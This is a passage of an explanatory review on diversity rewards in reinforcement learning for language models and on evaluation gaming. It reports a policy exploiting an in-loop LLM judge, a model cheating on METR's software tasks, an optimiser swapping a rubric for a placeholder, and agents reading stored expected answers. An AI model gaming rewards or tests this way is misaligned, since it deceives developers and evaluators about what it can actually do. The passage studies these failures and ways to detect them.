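*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) changes GRPO so that correct solutions to a question share a fixed amount of reward, with larger shares for those that add something new. The method measures novelty by comparing numerical representations of the solutions' meaning. If three solutions are correct, two of them identical and the third unrelated, ordinary GRPO gives each a reward of 1. With the method's scaling constant set at 1, the new rule gives the unrelated solution 1.16 and the other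 two 0.92 each. Wrong answers get nothing, so the policy can't earn reward by varying them.

On the five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B to 46.9 per cent, compared with 39.3 for GRPO and 30.7 for the base model. It also stayed ahead of GRPO as the number of attempts increased to 64. The advantage in average accuracy may be partly due to how the researchers measured it. Two of the benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. All the published AIME scores for GRPO and the base models are multiples of one thirtieth, as would be expected from a single attempt at each problem, although Chen and colleagues describe averaging over 16. On the other three benchmarks, the method's lead over GRPO for Qwen3-4B is 2.4 points, compared with 7.6 across all five.

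*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) instead trains the policy towards a fixed target, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, except that here a larger β gives the reward more influence. If r is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for the rest, the probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same factor. Suppose a model uses three correct methods in 10, 6 and 4 per cent of its answers and gets the other 80 per cent wrong. If exp(β) is 16, the sharesof the three methods become 40, 24 and 16 per cent, so the model is right 80 per cent of the time and the methods keep their proportions.

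They tested this on a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The share of problems solved within five attempts rose by an average of 2 points across eight combinations of benchmark and answer length. GPT-5.4 then compared sets of correct solutions from the trained and base models, presented in random order. On a mathematics benchmark, it judged the trained model's set more varied for 12.4 per cent of problems and the base model's for 5.1 per cent, with the rest tied. On a coding benchmark, the figures were 31.2 and 19.3 per cent. An older training method that only maximises reward showed no such advantage.

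The comparison may slightly favour the trained model. Ahmadi and colleagues removed wrong answers but required only one correct solution from each model, so a model that was right more often had more solutions in which variety could appear. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by always estimating variety for 16 correct solutions.

### A judge of variety inside the training loop

Many attempts to reward variety use a proxy such as different wording or different equations. Lee and colleagues found that rewriting could make two solutions with the same approach look more different than two solutions with different approaches. They tested three existing training methods that reward such proxies. After training with each method, Qwen2.5-3B used fewer approaches than the base model, and over three training runs none of the methods clearly did better than ordinary GRPO. With one method, 81 per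 cent of the gain in textual variety came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach.

The researchers therefore tried to reward variety of approach directly. For each problem, the model being trained wrote eight solutions, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an openly available language model, grouped the correct ones by approach. In one version, each correct solution earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the number of solutions in its group. If all eight solutions are correct and share an approach, the bonuses add up to 2.83. If they divide evenly between two approaches, the total is 4. The total also rises to 4 if all eight share an approach but the judge mistakes a change of notation in four of them for a second approach.

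The other two versions were a "linear" bonus of 1/n and a "smoothed" bonus that was less sensitive to small groups. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with all three and kept GPT-5.2 as the held-out judge.

| Policy | Solved in one attempt | Approaches, in-loop Qwen judge | Approaches, held-out GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.2% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 27.8% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
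| With 1/√n bonus | 29.7% | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| With smoothed bonus | 29.4% | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| With linear bonus | 29.5% | 1.71 | 1.49 |

All three policies were less varied than the base model, even when measured by the judge that supplied the reward. That judge counted more approaches in two of the policies' solutions than in GRPO's, by 0.08 for one and less than 0.01 for the other. The held-out judge counted fewer approaches in each policy's solutions than in GRPO's.

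The clearest sign of gaming is that Qwen counted more approaches than GPT-5.2 did for all three policies trained on Qwen's verdicts, but fewer for the base model and GRPO, which were not. With the 1/√n bonus, the count fell from the base model's by 18 per cent according to Qwen and by 38 per cent according to GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to exploit preferences peculiar to the judge instead of broadening its approaches. They regard designing a reward that avoids this as an unsolved problem.

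Chance could explain the small gains on Qwen's count, but it is less likely to explain the losses on GPT-5.2's. When the researchers repeated ordinary GRPO three times, GPT-5.2's count averaged 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The policy with the 1/√n bonus was about 3.1 standard deviations below that average, and the other two trained on Qwen's verdicts were about 2.3 and 2.4 below. The experiment covered one small model, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit.

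GPT-5.2 is also an imperfect reference. For a policy trained to vary its wording, it counted 1.52 approaches and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 1.76, although neither judge had supplied a reward. That gap is nearly as large as some of the losses in the experiment, so a second held-out judge would make the result more reliable.

### When gaming spoils a measurement

Gaming can also leave evaluators unable to say what a finished system can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes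 that task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It then had to decide how to score the attempts in which the model cheated. R&D World reports the results:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
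| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (interval of 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

In an invented example, a model tries ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last method puts its 50 per cent horizon above 16 hours.

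Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication.

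METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents involved in a security incident in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand their evaluation's scorer.

### Held-out judges, fixed checks, new rubrics and audits

A held-out judge is the most useful of these remedies for checking whether a gain is real, and it can be cheap. Lee and colleagues spent about $7 per policy to have GPT-5.2 sort solutions to 150 problems. But the judge loses some of its independence if developers keep choosing the version it scores highest, because this also favours versions that benefit from its errors. Developers can reduce this risk by using the judge rarely and keeping another for the final test.

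Held-out cases are a weaker safeguard than a held-out judge. Wahi set aside 19 of the 100 cases in his largest suite and reported that a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the other 81 and by 10.5 points on the 19. The gain on the 19 was two cases. More importantly, the same judge scored both groups, so a preamble full of words that the judge scores highly would have raised both pass rates.

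Fixed checks are rules that no model can override. In Wahi's system, they limit the size of each change and reject instructions that tell the agent to read files. A rejection stands even if an LLM reviewer approves the change. This is sensible, because the reviewer approved six changes that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The system detected the drops by rerunning the tests and reversed all six changes.

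A fixed scoring rule can make metric gaming possible. In an early version of the system Wahi describes, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the scoring program entered a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's own scores, so the average error dropped from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as its best version. Wahi lists this among 13 cases in which the automatic checks intervened, but elsewhere he writes that only a human audit caught it.

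An easy way to check for gaming is to include a canary case, a test that no honest agent can pass. Wahi found the idea by accident when a faulty case in a 47-case suite required agents to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents scored 47 out of 47 because they had found stored copies of the expected answers. Without file access, the score under the same instructions was 32 out of 47 (68.1 per cent). A perfect score on a suite with a canary is therefore a warning sign of gaming, although an agent that recognised the canary could fail it deliberately.

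Any of these checks can miss narrowing. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of its output fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. Developers who care about diversity have to measure it separately.

Less evidence supports updating the rubric. Wahi's six rounds tested whether new instructions brought a judge closer to its reference scores, not whether they made it harder to game. A new rubric would remove the reward for phrases that worked only on the old one, much as Pearson's new detectors caught old templates. But an optimiser can search for new phrases after every change, and scores from different rubrics are hard to compare over time. Changing the rubric also does little if the judge's underlying preferences stay the same.

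Human audits can uncover faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, but they are slow and people disagree. In Lee and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on 91 per cent of algebra cases but only 67 per cent of those in geometry or in counting and probability. Random audits also often miss rare faults. If gaming occurs in 5 per cent of answers, a reviewer who reads 50 at random and always recognises it has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance is 22 per cent. Auditors can improve their odds by also reading answers on which two judges disagree, such as solutions that Qwen counted as separate approaches but GPT-5.2 grouped together.
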